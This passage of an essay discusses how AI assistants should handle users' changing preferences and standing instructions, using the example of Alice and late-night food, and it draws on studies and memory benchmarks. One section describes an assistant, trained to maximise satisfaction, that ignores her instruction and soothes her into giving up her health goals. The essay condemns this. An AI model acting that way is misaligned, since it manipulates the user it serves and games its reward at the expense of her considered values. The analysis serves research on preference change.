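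If Alice simply tells the assistant to order the food, it should remind her of her earlier instruction and decline. If the latest request always decided, nobody could ever ask an assistant for this kind of help. Declining also restricts her little, because she can phone the restaurant herself. If the assistant controlled her bank card and blocked the payment, it would restrict her much more and go beyond her instruction, which was only to refuse to help her.

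If she then says she is withdrawing the instruction, the assistant generally has to accept this, even if it suspects she will regret it in the morning. She could protect herself by choosing in advance that a withdrawal takes effect only after a day. Most cravings would pass by then but a real change of mind would last, so the assistant could tell them apart without judging her motives. The drawback is an occasional late meal. As with Washington State's mental health directives, she must choose the restriction explicitly, and she should always be able to end the arrangement by waiting a day.

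When illness or alcohol prevents Alice from weighing the decision, her later request has less authority. But an assistant usually has only her messages to go on, and a few spelling mistakes at midnight are poor evidence of incapacity. If the request is only about a burger, the assistant may treat her as it would on any other evening. But suppose she has bipolar disorder and has told the assistant not to transfer her savings if she seems manic. If she later asks for a transfer while seeming manic, the assistant may hold it and contact whoever she named, because the loss could be large and she foresaw the situation.

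If Alice is permanently impaired by dementia and enjoys her chips, Dworkin might say that her old concern for her health still counts toward her good. Her earlier instruction gives the assistant some reason to refuse, but she probably gave it to stay well for a life she can no longer lead. The people caring for her should decide whether the instruction still applies, and the assistant may follow their decision.

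### A change the assistant caused

Carroll and colleagues also describe a case in which Alice's assistant learned in training to maximise her future satisfaction. It found that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. It therefore ignores her first instruction and supports her in eating badly every day, and she ends up truly satisfied. At the time she gave the instruction, Alice would have been horrified by this and called it manipulation.

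As with Bob, the contented Alice may be better off by her current standards, at least if she stays well, but the assistant has still wronged her. She gave it authority to help her carry out a plan, and it used that authority to make her give up the plan. It must not do this, even if she will later approve.

Once the harm is done, the assistant should tell Alice what happened, give her the facts about her health and let her decide again. Refusing her new orders would frustrate a woman who sincerely wants her dinner, and secretly reviving her old worries would manipulate her a second time. If she keeps her new preference, it is hers to act on. Until she has decided, the assistant may help with an occasional meal but must not treat her contentment as permission to soothe her further. The developers shouldn't count her contentment as a success when they next train the system either, or they will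 teach it to manipulate other users in the same way.

Not every change that an assistant causes is of this kind. It might tell Alice about a new study, or argue that she is being too strict with herself, and she might change her mind after thinking it over. Both Tan's paper and Carroll's cite Nora Ammann's work on how to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate changes in values. Tan and colleagues draw on Ammann to point out that people can change their values voluntarily, for instance by practising an art until they appreciate it. They want an assistant to leave room for exploration and reflection without manipulating or restricting a person's values. On this approach, how Alice came to change her mind matters more than how she feels afterwards. Soothing her so that she stops thinking about her health would be illegitimate, whereas an honest argument that she could reject would not. But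 much influence lies between these, such as a reassuring tone or a choice of which studies to mention. As the cases of Bob and Diana showed, a formula that uses only ratings can't determine whether such influence is legitimate.

### What people's choices reveal about a change

An assistant that treats these cases differently has to recognise which one it faces. *Moral Change or Noise?* gives some idea of how hard this is. In the study, people repeatedly chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them, and how much they used to drink. Participants made 60 choices in each session. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people wouldn't remember them. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five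 sessions within about two weeks.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, people changed their answer to the same question between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the question, and did so more often when the case involved more trade-offs. The paper also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The models for two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

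This instability made people harder to predict. The researchers compared the 147 participants who were steadiest on both measures with the 153 who were least steady on both. Models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices together, but that model was less accurate than the individual models for every group. Predictions for the unsteady group also tended to get worse as people made more choices after the training.

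Alice's assistant could easily mistake a moment of wavering for a change of mind. Suppose that 5 in 100 people in her position have really changed their minds and would order the food on 90 per cent of evenings, while the others would order it on 15 per cent. If Alice orders it once, the chance that she has changed her mind is only 24 per cent. If she orders it on each of three evenings, the chance rises to 92 per cent. But that assumes the three orders are independent, and they may all come from one stressful week. The study also concerned hypothetical decisions about strangers, over days rather than years, so we can't use it to estimate how often people waver about their own dinner.

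Repetition can show that a preference has lasted, but not why it changed. Many of the steadier participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics over the sessions. They may have been getting tired or have worked out what mattered to them. *Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. Similarly, a year of increasing exceptions in Alice's order history would look much the same whether she had given up an ideal, drifted away from it, or listened to an assistant that kept telling her not to worry.

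Events in a person's life are also weak evidence that their preferences have changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over thirteen weeks. Participants described a new experience they had planned and rated six of their preferences that it might affect, then rated them again about two weeks later. The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. By this measure, 17.5 per cent of the 470 events they could assess changed preferences. The threshold is demanding, and some changes take longer than two weeks, but an assistant that assumed a new job had changed someone's tastes would probably be wrong more often than right.

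### Assistants that remember outdated preferences

An assistant with long-term memory can also make the simpler mistake of acting on a preference after the user has made clear that it is out of date. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested this with a user who first says that she learns best visually and later says that she prefers reading. Another message mentions the visual preference but says it is no longer current. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, answered with the old preference 14.8 per cent of the time, and 36.7 per cent when that message was closer to the final question. GPT-4o never answered with it. Both models are old, so the result shows that this failure can happen, but not how common it is in current assistants.

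People often don't announce the change. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that she has broken her leg. The tests check whether the assistant infers that she isn't cycling, corrects a question that assumes she is, and avoids suggesting a bicycle when she asks for a commuting plan. The best system tested was right 55.2 per cent of the time.

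However, the cyclist may still love cycling even though her circumstances have changed. If an assistant deleted that preference, it would make a new mistake when her leg healed. It would also be a mistake to drop Alice's instruction because she ate cake at a wedding. *PairPref* (2026) isolates this problem by keeping a preference valid and varying whether it suits the situation.

*HorizonBench* comes closer to testing a change in what someone wants. Li and colleagues generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but never says so. Models choose among five replies, one of which may suit the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 20 per cent, and ten models did worse, partly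 because the researchers kept only questions that all five models on a panel, some of them also among the 25, had answered wrongly without seeing the conversations.

All 25 models chose the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors had been evenly spread, but the effect was modest. On average, the outdated reply made up 29.2 per cent of wrong answers, rather than the expected 25 per cent. Accuracy was only 2.7 points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to be working out what the user wants at all.

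In a further test, Li and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the conversations relevant to each of 200 questions. The models scored 27.0 and 58.0 per cent, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 points. An assistant that is unsure whether Alice has changed her mind should therefore ask her, since a plain answer helps it more than a longer record does.

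The design of an assistant's memory also affects how well it follows changed preferences. Many assistants search past conversations for passages that resemble the current request. When Claude Opus 4.5 relied on keyword search, its accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1 to 42.2 per cent. A conversation about becoming a chief executive doesn't mention how the user likes to discuss philosophy, so a search about philosophy misses it. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes a user whose tastes in food change over twenty tasks. An assistant that kept a running summary, and crossed out spicy food and pork when she stopped liking them, did better than one that searched old records. But summaries can also lead assistants to apply preferences where they don't belong. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) ran assistants through 99 sessions with four simulated users and found that memory kept in files had this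 effect, though it also helped them choose the right preference.

These tests mostly treat the newer preference as the right one. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) explicitly instructs its AI judge to treat using the newer preference as correct and the older one as outdated. That is reasonable for learning styles and restaurants, but it would mark an assistant wrong for refusing Alice's late-night order, even though she had asked it to refuse. An assistant trained to do well on such a test would learn to drop standing instructions just when they are needed. A proper test would need users who say in advance which later requests they want the assistant to refuse.

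### Serving Alice's values instead of her latest request

Tan and colleagues think it is a mistake for an AI assistant to aim at satisfying preferences. People form their preferences from their values, and the preferences shift with context, experience and the people around them. If someone is content to trade quality against cost when buying groceries, an assistant can maximise a score for that task, but the score doesn't measure how this week's shopping fits with the rest of her life. Tan and colleagues also disagree with Pettigrew, who treats a person as a series of selves and gives each a weight, because they think this ignores the practical unity that makes her one person.

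One proposal is that developers train assistants to meet the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to work out together. On this view, a good assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants. It helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is best, and it recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests.

This proposal fits the easier cases well. The assistant would refuse the late-night burger, because Alice's request conflicts with something she still values. If Alice has decided that company matters more, it would help her, because her values have changed. But if she is hungry and insists, respect for her autonomy favours ordering the food while respect for her values favours refusing, and Tan and colleagues don't say which comes first. An explicit rule about withdrawing instructions would settle the conflict,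 and Alice could choose the rule herself.

The proposal also gives other people some influence over what counts as helping Alice. In the usual training method, paid raters compare answers for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Tan and colleagues point out that these ratings express a standard for good answers, not what the raters want for themselves. If most raters think a caring assistant keeps people away from fast food, Alice's assistant may be reluctant to help her get it even after she has permanently changed her mind.

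Kanwal and Tran keep preferences but divide them into layers: passing wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and general values. Alice's craving and her wish to be healthy belong to different layers, which explains how she can have both. They propose a limit on the total conflict between layers that an assistant may cause over time. An assistant that keeps ordering fast food for Alice while she still wants to be healthy would exceed this limit.

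But an assistant can also reduce the conflict by persuading Alice to stop caring about her health. Suppose the conflict counts as 1 on each day that she eats badly and minds. Over a hundred days the total is 100, but if the assistant soothes her for ten days and she then stops minding, the total is 10. The limit on regret doesn't prevent this, just as it didn't protect Bob. The limit on factual errors does if the assistant misled her about her condition. If it got her to care less without telling her anything false, the remaining safeguard is the limit on how far it may move her preferences, which still has no number.
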